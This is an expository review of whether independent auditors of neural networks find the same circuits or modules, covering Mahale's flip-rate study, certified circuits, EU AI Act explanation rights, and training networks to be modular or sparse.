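There is also an argument that networks should divide naturally into parts, and that different observers should be able to find them. It starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that the world favours certain high-level summaries, so different minds and machines that learn about it will tend to arrive at the same ones. A forum post, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, extends this to the inside of a network, predicting that a capable model will consist of specialised modules that exchange messages in consistent formats.

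In the post's example, a customer ordering a sculpture has to send the artist a message that picks out one sculpture from all the possible ones. If there are only a few, a number is enough, provided that both always use the same numbering. If there are a great many, the message has to describe the sculpture piece by piece, for example by the number of figures and the expression on each face. Each piece of the description has to mean the same thing every time, so someone who intercepted enough messages could learn the format and read all later ones. If a network's modules communicate like this, an observer who decodes one interface learns about everything that passes through it.

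A software engineer commenting on the post doubted this, after five years of reading the source code of InnoDB, the storage part of the MySQL database. The engineer expected large working systems to have no clear module boundaries by default. One example was the function row_search_mvcc, which has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Nearly every search of the database runs it, so people have been improving it for 20 years. The engineer thought gradual improvement favours the easiest available fix, which is usually to reuse an existing variable, whatever it was for. A network in training would likewise connect a neuron directly to any other that supplies useful information, unless its design prevents this.

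Another commenter disagreed, seeing signs that the function does have parts, even though the programmers never formally separated them. Even at 1,500 lines, the function is a small part of the whole program, and comments in the code divide it into five phases. Its conditions use perhaps four to eight terms each, out of hundreds of available variables. But the commenter conceded that nobody has a good definition of modularity that would let someone identify a program's natural parts.

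The customer and the artist need a shared format because they are two separate people with one channel between them. The example therefore assumes what is in dispute, which is whether a network has separate modules. The little evidence available from weights is closer to the engineer's view, since the modules that Filan and colleagues found in classifiers were only weakly separated. However, those networks were small, and the post's prediction is about far more capable systems.

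The natural abstraction hypothesis could be right that different observers will find the same concepts in a model, even if they don't agree on which units carry them. The copying experiments are a modest example, since the circuits differed but the method of copying seemed to be the same. Another comment on the post points out that some people look for modules with few connections between them, while others look for modules whose messages a person can understand. If the hypothesis holds, both searches might lead to the same modules, but the commenter had only a hand-waving argument for this and suggested trying to prove it.

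### Several answers to the same question

Pluralism and non-identifiability concern different situations, although some people take pluralism to make non-identifiability harmless. Pluralism covers the case of the shops' chatbot well, because its developer and auditor ask different questions and so can use different decompositions without contradicting each other.

Different purposes can't account for the conflicting explanations of the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the way of simplifying the network fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if they share both but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different units. If one analyst says that the first unit computes "not both" and another says that it computes "neither", calling both perspectives valuable doesn't settle what the unit does.

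Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if one behaviour has several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Researchers could likewise accept any explanation of a network that predicts its behaviour and lets people control it.

For this to work, the rival explanations have to make the same predictions about everything the observer cares about. In the invented network with the duplicate unit r, they don't. One analyst reports the circuit {p, q} and another reports {r, q}, and both circuits predict the output perfectly. But if someone reads the first report and removes p, expecting the network to stop computing XOR, it will still compute XOR because r does the same job. The second report fails in the same way if someone removes r. It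 would be better to report that the network needs q and either p or r. This is true, both analysts could accept it, and a reader could work out from it which units to remove.

A conflict between explanations sometimes disappears when analysts test more interventions and claim less. Similarly, saying that the unit counts its inputs makes both readings of it unnecessary. It is unclear how many of the 45,702 explanations of the XOR network would merge in this way, and those that name different algorithms may not.

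An auditor could make the same mistake with refusals. They may find a circuit that produces refusals to dangerous requests without the rest of the model. That circuit is enough to produce refusals, but the model may not need it, since another part of the model may serve as a backup.

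## Whether two auditors would report the same thing

People read an explanation of a model for different reasons, so a disagreement between auditors matters more to some readers than to others. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Suppose a lender uses such a system to assess loan applicants. The people who built the system are its creators, the staff who run it for customers are its operators, and the senior staff who decide how to use its output are its executors. The applicant is the decision-subject, past applicants whose records trained the system are data-subjects, and a regulator who investigates it is an examiner.

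A lending system's creators want to improve it, while an applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan and what would change the decision. The lender may prefer not to reveal this in case applicants game the system. An examiner often has to reconstruct a past decision, and Tomsett and colleagues hold that an explanation generated later should be identical to the one given at the time. An auditor can meet that requirement by saving every setting and rerunning the same analysis, but a second auditor using different settings might still report something different.

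The roles overlap. Someone who plans a route on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor or the patient. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied practitioners in industry and used only three roles: people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use them. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists confuse what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want details of individual cases without being an expert in machine learning.

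How much it matters that two auditors disagree may depend on what the reader will do with the explanation. A developer will use it to change the model, so if the auditors name different components and changing either one fixes the fault, their disagreement matters little. Someone who certifies the model needs a statement that another competent auditor would confirm. A person who was refused a loan needs a reason to contest, and if two auditors name different reasons, that person won't know which to argue against. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

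### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these readers legal rights, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must document. This includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", how the software components fit together, and which technical measures help users interpret the system's outputs. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess some systems before they go on sale.

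Two other provisions concern people outside the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, whoever oversees a system in use must be able to interpret its output correctly. According to its *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organisation that used the system, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

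The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on documentation and oversight to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation did not change the start date for Article 86, which the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what anyone can demand before then.

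None of these provisions mentions circuits. A provider could probably describe a model's general logic through its design and training, and a lender could explain a refusal by the applicant's income and debts. The Act also does not require two assessors to reach the same conclusion. It is relevant here only if a provider uses a circuit as evidence, because readers would then need to know whether another analyst would have found the same circuit.

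### Many defensible ways to run one analysis

Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint dated 12 August. Mahale preregistered the study, publishing the analysis plan and the thresholds for each conclusion before the main run. The study covers one small language model, GPT-2 small, and one task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". The model has 32,491 connections, any of which can be part of a circuit.

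An analyst has to make seven choices to find a circuit. Mahale took every option for each choice from a published implementation, so a competent auditor could defend any of them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective: what the scores for connections are meant to measure | 7 |
| Ablation: what replaces the signal on a removed connection | 7 |
| Corruption: how to alter the prompts for comparison | 4 |
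| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Seed that selects the sample of prompts | 5 |

A specification is one full set of choices. Only five of the seven ablation methods use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. This gives 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit passed the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

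Auditors report statements rather than lists of connections, so Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a claim. A claim for overseers covers which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed over many components. A claim for affected persons starts with the part of the input that mattered most. Both versions come in three levels of detail, each refining the coarser one before it. Mahale decided against having a language model write the claims because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

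### The flip rate and the filability rule

The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different claims. If n_c of N specifications give claim c,

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose ten specifications give "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.6, so two distinct specifications chosen at random give different answers 60% of the time.

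Mahale's filability rule uses the share of specifications that give the most common claim, which is also 60% here. An auditor first sets a tolerance α and may file the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α. With a tolerance of 20%, the share must be at least 80%, so "early" fails. If nine of the ten specifications had given "early", the claim would pass even with a tolerance of 10%. The flip rate would still be 20%, because each of the nine differs from the tenth.

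The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. The auditor declares the range of defensible settings, with a source for each, and reports how many lead to the same claim. But agreement among settings doesn't show that the claim is true, and an auditor could pass by declaring a narrow range or by making the claim so vague that nearly every circuit fits it.

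### What the claims said

For overseers, 73.2% of pairs gave different claims at the middle level of detail. The most common claim made up 41.1% of the total, but even the most lenient tolerance in the plan required 80%. The table shows how often each claim occurred.

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
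| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common claims place the same behaviour in early layers and in late layers. This may often reflect a difference in how much of the network each circuit covers, rather than the contradiction Mahale describes. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and Mahale's counts imply that about 87% of the "early, distributed" claims came from circuits with at least 5,000. A sparse circuit in the late layers could lie entirely inside one of these. Both claims could then be correct, but a regulator comparing them could not tell.

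The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 4%, but this doesn't show that circuits of similar size have little in common. By the same counts, one circuit was at least 20 times as large as the other in just over half of all pairs. Such a pair can't overlap by more than 5%, even if one circuit contains the other.

Mahale removed the effect of size by reducing the claim to the dominant layers and comparing only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the plan's 20% limit.

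That figure averages very different cases. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size with 2,000 connections or fewer, the flip rate was about 45% when the claim included the size class. The claims were consistent only for circuits too large to explain much, since a circuit with 10,000 connections contains nearly a third of the model's connections.

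### Comparing the circuits with random ones

To see whether the circuits were more consistent than chance, Mahale replaced each one with a random set of the same number of connections and recomputed the claims. Across all sizes combined, the claims differed in 73.2% of pairs for the real circuits and 67.7% for the random sets, so the real circuits seem to be less consistent than chance.

Large sets make the comparison misleading. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the model, so every such set leads to the same claim. These sets make up about 45% of the total and so lower the overall flip rate. The table compares flip rates at selected sizes.

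| Connections | Real circuits | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over pairs of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random sets, so circuit discovery does find something about the model. Real circuits are less consistent than random sets at sizes from 500 to 2,000 connections, but random sets of those sizes are consistent only because they touch almost everything.

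### Whether a standard method would help

A regulator might respond by prescribing some of the choices. Mahale computed the flip rate among specifications that share one choice but may differ in the rest:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 72.3% |
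| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but more than half of the pairs still disagree when both circuits use the same metric. The 59.4% figure mainly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the circuit degrades the output. The threshold rejected almost no circuits under comprehensiveness but 63% to 78% under each of the other three metrics, so about 77% of the pairs behind the figure compare circuits that both used comprehensiveness.

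The seed hardly matters, so an auditor who only reran the analysis on new samples of prompts would see little of the problem. The choices that most change the circuits also differ from those that most change the claims. The combination of ablation and corruption accounts for about 79% of the variation in circuit size, yet fixing the ablation alone lowers the flip rate by only three percentage points. Fixing both might lower it considerably more, because so much of the disagreement comes from differences in size, but Mahale's results cover fixing only one choice at a time.

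### Overseers and affected persons

| Reader | Level of detail | Possible claims found | Flip rate | Share of the commonest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | coarse | 3 | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | medium | 9 | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Overseer | fine | 12 | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Affected person | coarse | 2 | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| Affected person | medium | 4 | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected person | fine | 8 | 67.4% | 47.9% |

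No version reaches 80% agreement. The coarse claim for affected persons comes closest, but it has only two possible values. With k possible claims, the flip rate can't go much above 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two claims and 89% for nine. The flip rate is 79% of this maximum for the coarse claim for affected persons and 82% for the medium claim for overseers, so explanations for affected persons would be only slightly more consistent than those for overseers.

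Even moderate disagreement is serious for the person affected. If the task were a loan decision, one auditor might report that the system relied mainly on the applicant's income, and another that it relied on their address. An applicant who suspected discrimination would have a case on the second account but perhaps not on the first. The lender could avoid relying on either auditor's circuit by changing only the address and checking whether the decision changes. Tomsett and colleagues mention that examiners may want to run such "what-if" tests.

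No auditors took part, so the flip rate is not the probability that two real auditors would disagree. Mahale's grid counts every specification equally, and two specifications picked at random usually differ in most of the seven choices. Real auditors would tend to use the popular settings and might have learned from the same tutorial, so they would probably agree more often. Some of that agreement would come from shared habits, as did the agreement among Parnas's programmers on the flowchart design.

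The grid could also be too small, since it includes only methods that one library offers. Other ways of sorting circuits into size classes gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the choice of sorting method matters little. It is unknown whether the results hold for larger models or other tasks. Mahale had preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m, another small language model, but had not yet run it when the preprint appeared.

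### Different circuits or one mechanism

A critic could accept these numbers but argue that they don't matter. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for copying, the connections differed but the circuits did the same job. If the same is true here, Mahale's auditors would be describing the same mechanism from different samples of its parts.

Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits get the same prompts right. On average, they agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the adjusted Rand index. If these two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, kappa would be (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.05. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so knowing which prompts one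 circuit got right is almost no help in predicting which ones another got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is evidence against the critic, but it's weaker than it looks from the number alone, because the least accurate circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts. If the model only has to prefer one of two names, that is barely better than chance, and two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism they came from.

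For the most accurate circuits, which are right about 95% of the time, kappa depends on the few prompts they get wrong. Those errors could come from the ablation, since circuits in the grid run with different signals in place of the missing connections. Two circuits with the same mechanism could therefore fail on different prompts. Mahale also doesn't explain how the test matched prompts across seeds and prompt versions. If it compared results on different prompts, kappa would be close to zero even for identical mechanisms.

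The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and changed how common the words were, whereas Mahale changed the method, which gives circuits more opportunity to differ in substance. A more direct comparison would apply Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer test to Mahale's circuits, testing transfer between analysts' settings instead of between word frequencies.

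Even if the circuits shared one mechanism, the auditors' reports would still differ, because Mahale's claims for overseers describe a circuit's location and size, which vary between circuits that do the same job. The objection is therefore a reason to report something else, such as "the model looks for the name that appears only once", and to test that claim by changing the names in the prompt. Mahale's study doesn't show whether auditors would agree on such claims.

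## Ways to make decompositions agree

A remedy for disagreement works only on the cause it was designed for. Rerunning an analysis with new seeds won't reconcile two auditors who use different methods, and a shared method won't help a developer and an auditor agree if they want to know different things.

| Cause of disagreement | Remedy | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds or small changes in the data | Run the analysis many times and keep the parts that recur | Extra runs, and gaps where the runs disagree | The recurring parts alone don't produce the behaviour |
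| Methods and settings | Fix one specification in advance | All observers share its blind spots | Other defensible settings or new interventions contradict the report |
| Purposes | Keep several decompositions and a map between them | Someone must test the map and renew it after retraining | Changing one module has effects that the map didn't predict |
| A network without clear modules | Train the network to have them | Worse performance or more computing | The modules are separate but have no recognisable function |

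### Voting on every part of a circuit

To keep circuits from changing with the sample of examples, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a voting procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the data set with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples and record which parts (neurons or connections) it selects.
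3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a part in the final circuit if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%. Rule it out if the share of runs that omit it is reliably above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the circuit.

The random deletions make a guarantee possible. Suppose a second auditor's data set differs from the first in r examples. A run can only turn out differently if it keeps at least one of them. The chance of deleting all of them is pʳ, so the differences can change a part's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as

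τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, which means r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Adding, removing or replacing one image can lower a share by at most 0.4, so a share of 0.95 could fall to 0.55. Two such changes could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one change.

Their theorem is stronger than this argument supports. It states that every certified part stays certified within r changes, so the circuit stays the same. The proof shows only that each part keeps its majority. A share of 0.55 is a majority but is below the 0.95 threshold, so an auditor with the changed data would abstain on that part and report a different circuit.

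The procedure does make direct contradictions unlikely. For one auditor to include a part that the other rules out, its share would have to fall from above 0.95 to below 0.05. With p = 0.6, that takes at least five changed examples. (All of this holds with 99.9% confidence, because 1,000 runs only estimate the shares.)

The guarantee covers changes in the data but not in the method, and it doesn't show that the circuit is correct. If a discovery method ignored its examples and always returned the same ten neurons, those neurons would win every vote. The guarantee for images is also narrow, because each class had 50 images and two auditors who collected their own sets would differ in far more than one.

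For text, Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. To do this, they deleted each prompt with probability 0.99, which left an average of one prompt per run. The resulting circuit consists roughly of the connections that the method would select given nearly any single prompt.

The table compares certified circuits with circuits found by the same discovery methods without voting, each at the size where it was most accurate. Size is the share of the network's candidate parts that the circuit contains.

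| Network and test | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 83% accurate, size 70% | 95% accurate, size 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 60% accurate, size 40% | 94% accurate, size 34% |
| GPT-2, who receives something | 100% accurate, size 30% | 100% accurate, size 13% |
| GPT-2, completing a range of years | 100% accurate, size 4% | 100% accurate, size 1% |

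The language circuits are smaller and no less accurate. The image accuracies are harder to interpret, because each class's circuit was tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The full network gets only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, so a bias towards the circuit's own class may explain part of the 94%. On a vision transformer, another type of image network, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

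The circuits were highly repeatable, with an average overlap of 0.97 over 40 repetitions that used different random deletions but the same images and method. When Anani and colleagues searched again on different kinds of images, certified circuits usually changed less than ordinary ones.

Certification took 2.4 times as long as a single run on ResNet-101, because the program scored each image once and reused the scores. A discovery method that must start over for every subsample would take about 1,000 times as long. A high abstention rate is a warning sign. With 50 images per class, requiring a guarantee against more than about three changes raised abstentions towards 50–75% and reduced accuracy. Larger data sets solved this problem.

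### Keeping only the parts that recur

An auditor can apply the same idea less formally by running an analysis several times and reporting only the results that recur, as Gerasimov and colleagues did when they pooled SAE latents into a more stable dictionary. Latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were generally more stable in later layers, so an auditor would have less to report about early layers.

This filter can discard something essential. The invented XOR network with a duplicate unit needs q and either p or r. If half of the runs return {p, q} and the other half return {r, q}, a rule that keeps only parts found in 95% of runs keeps only q. A network with only q always outputs 0, which is wrong for two of the four inputs. The auditor should therefore test whether the recurring parts reproduce the behaviour without the rest. If they don't, it may help to look for parts that replace each other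 across runs and report them as alternatives.

Results can also agree more closely at one level of description than at another. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a way to change a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The method uses contrasting examples to find a circuit of SAE latents, then averages the latents' directions to make a vector for each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits found from two samples of examples had connections with a Jaccard overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and they changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts.

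An auditor could therefore report the vector and its effect with more confidence than the individual connections. But averages tend to resemble each other even when they are taken over different latents, so the auditor should compare these similarities with those between averages of randomly chosen latents. The evidence is also limited to only two samples.

### Agreeing on the method in advance

When auditors disagree because of their methods, they can adopt one specification before anyone sees a result. This makes audits comparable and prevents anyone from choosing settings to get a convenient answer. The specification has to cover every choice, because in Mahale's study fixing any one choice still left more than half of the pairs in disagreement.

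*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) recommends that researchers state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it, the pruning threshold, and the rules for scoring parts and breaking ties. They should also give the random baseline, the level at which they compare circuits, and any control experiments. The tie-breaking rule turned out to matter a great deal, though it may seem trivial.

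Sheng and Fu trained language-model-style networks to predict the next step of short formal proofs. Some were dense, with no restriction on their weights, while others had up to 90% of their weights fixed at zero. To see whether a dense network and one with 75% zeros used the same attention heads, they ranked each network's 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through each head, then compared the top ten.

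On problems that both networks solved, the lists overlapped by 0.67 on average, about the value for two lists that share eight heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the order it listed them in. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were the same. A separate analysis without ties found an overlap of 0.006, hardly more than the 0.005 expected by chance.

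This experiment compared two networks, but the same thing could happen with two auditors of one network. If both use a program that breaks ties by head number, they will agree on which of the many tied heads to include because they share that rule.

Auditors can check for this by rerunning part of the analysis with other reasonable settings. They can also test predictions in ways the specification didn't use, for instance by removing the reported heads and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected on new prompts. If two auditors with the same specification make the same wrong prediction, the error probably comes from the specification.

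### Keeping several decompositions and a map

Observers with different purposes can each keep their own decomposition and record how the parts correspond, as architects do between views under ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010.

In an invented example, a small chatbot has 12 units in three layers. The developer groups the units by layer, while the auditor groups them by whether they affect refusals, medical answers or small talk. The complete model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The auditor removes the refusal units from one layer at a time and records how many of these requests the model still refuses.

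| | Refusals | Medical answers | Small talk | Requests refused without this layer's refusal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (units 1–4) | 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 97% |
| Layer 2 (units 5–8) | 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 8 | 40% |
| Layer 3 (units 9–12) | 11 | 9 | 10, 12 | 95% |

If the developer retrains layer 2, the table shows that someone should test the refusals again afterwards. If the auditor alters unit 7, someone should also check the medical answers, because that unit belongs to both groups. The table could also include the shop owner's abilities as further columns of test results, such as how often the model still explains the returns policy correctly.

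The last column is needed because the unit numbers alone don't show how much each unit matters. It also makes the map testable. The map suggests that small changes to layer 1 should hardly affect refusals, so if they have a large effect, the map has missed something, perhaps an interaction between layers. But even a good map doesn't make every claim translatable. For example, "removing the refusal group stops refusals" can't be translated into a definite claim about removing all of layer 2, which would damage other abilities too.

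Linking every pair of five decompositions takes ten separate maps. Describing each decomposition in terms of the same units takes only five lists, but this works poorly if individual units do several jobs.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built a map between two networks rather than between two decompositions of one network. They trained a network whose weights are mostly zero alongside an existing dense one. At several points in each layer, a "bridge" translates the dense network's activations into those of the sparse network and back. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires a mixture of the two networks, joined by a bridge, to give nearly the same output as the dense one.

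To test the map, the researchers found a part of the sparse network that represents whether a piece of code opened a string with a single or double quotation mark. They changed its activation from "double" to "single" and used the map to translate the change for the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Two auditors could test a map between their decompositions in the same way. One would change a part and use the map to find the corresponding change in the other's parts, and both would check whether the two changes have the same effect.

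### Training a network to have modules

If a network has no clear modules, training a different one may help more than improving the search. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assign the units on both sides of a weight matrix W to k modules and measure

C = (sum of W_ij² over pairs i, j in the same module) / (sum of W_ij² over all pairs).

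This clusterability is 1 if no weight crosses a boundary and about 1/k for k random modules. Because it squares the weights, large ones count for more. If two units each send a weight of 3 to their own module and a weight of 1 to the other, C is 18/20 = 0.9, even though a quarter of the total link strength crosses the boundary. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best division into two modules that the researchers found scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

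They then rewarded clusterability during training by minimising

loss = prediction error − λC,

where λ sets the importance of separate modules. The researchers did not search for modules first, because starting from a better grouping brought no lasting benefit. They simply divided the units into four equal blocks, and training weakened the connections between the blocks. An observer who didn't know about the blocks could probably recover them from the weights, but that would not show that each block does a different job.

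On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the circuits for individual classes smaller; those in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average. The penalty applied to only 0.37% of the network's weights, so it must have changed how the rest of the network worked. Some modules also specialised, including one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But arbitrary blocks in the ordinary network specialised too, so separating the modules did not make them more specialised.

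The results for language models were less encouraging. Gemma's modules did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry question, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues conclude that overall performance did not fall in the models they investigated, which doesn't fit their result for Gemma.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, let the boundaries emerge during training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train agents to move around small grids. Each unit has a position on a plane, and a connection becomes more expensive with its length d as well as the size of its weight w:

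penalty = λ Σ log((d − d₀)|w| + 1),

where d₀ adjusts the importance of length. From time to time, the program swaps the positions of units in a layer if this lowers the penalty. Units that work together therefore end up close together, and long connections disappear.

The networks split into modules for different directions of movement. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In this case the modules did have recognisable functions, although the tasks made this easy because movement along each axis is nearly a separate problem.

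At the point where modules emerged, the agents' success rates had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in a task of reaching the right key. Training took 17% longer on average, but the networks had at least 89% fewer parameters.

Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections without specifying any modules. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They trained these networks on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with similar overall performance.

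One circuit in a sparse network closes a string with the quotation mark that matches the opening one, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the network to get the depth wrong, and it did. Similarly capable dense networks made the same mistake.

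Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. An auditor who has to examine an existing chatbot can't retrain it as a sparse network. They could train a sparse stand-in with bridges, but would then have to show that each finding also holds for the original.

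### Whether observers agree more on these networks

Apparently no one has published a test of whether independent observers agree more about networks trained to be modular or sparse than about ordinary ones. Greater agreement is plausible, because smaller circuits give observers fewer parts to consider. But sparse networks can contain duplicate parts. In the nesting circuit, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and another researcher might have kept different parts.

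Soligo and colleagues come closest to comparing two observers. They divided each network once by its weights and once by how its units' activations vary together, and found that the adjusted Rand index between the two divisions rose with the penalty on long connections. However, their method merges the weight-based modules in whatever way most increases a score that includes this index, and merging raised the index by about a third on average. They merged modules at every penalty level, so the upward trend is still some evidence that the penalty increases agreement, but the values overstate how well two separate analyses would agree.

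Sheng and Fu repeated the same extraction on individual networks, including one with 75% of its weights at zero. The ten most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 between runs. At 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so nearly all of this agreement could be due to chance. However, the runs ranked the groups more similarly than chance would predict.

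Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested descriptions of single weights. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing the texts on which the removal mattered. They counted a weight as interpretable if the rule also held on new texts. This was true of 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights sampled from two sparse networks, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse networks still had a higher share of interpretable weights when other language models wrote the rules, but this doesn't show that two language models would describe the same weight in the same way.

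Researchers could test agreement directly by giving several teams a sparse network and a dense one of similar ability, and asking each team to explain the same behaviours in both. The researchers would have to correct the overlap between the teams' circuits for circuit size, because the sparse network's smaller circuits could otherwise make the teams seem to agree less about that network than they do.
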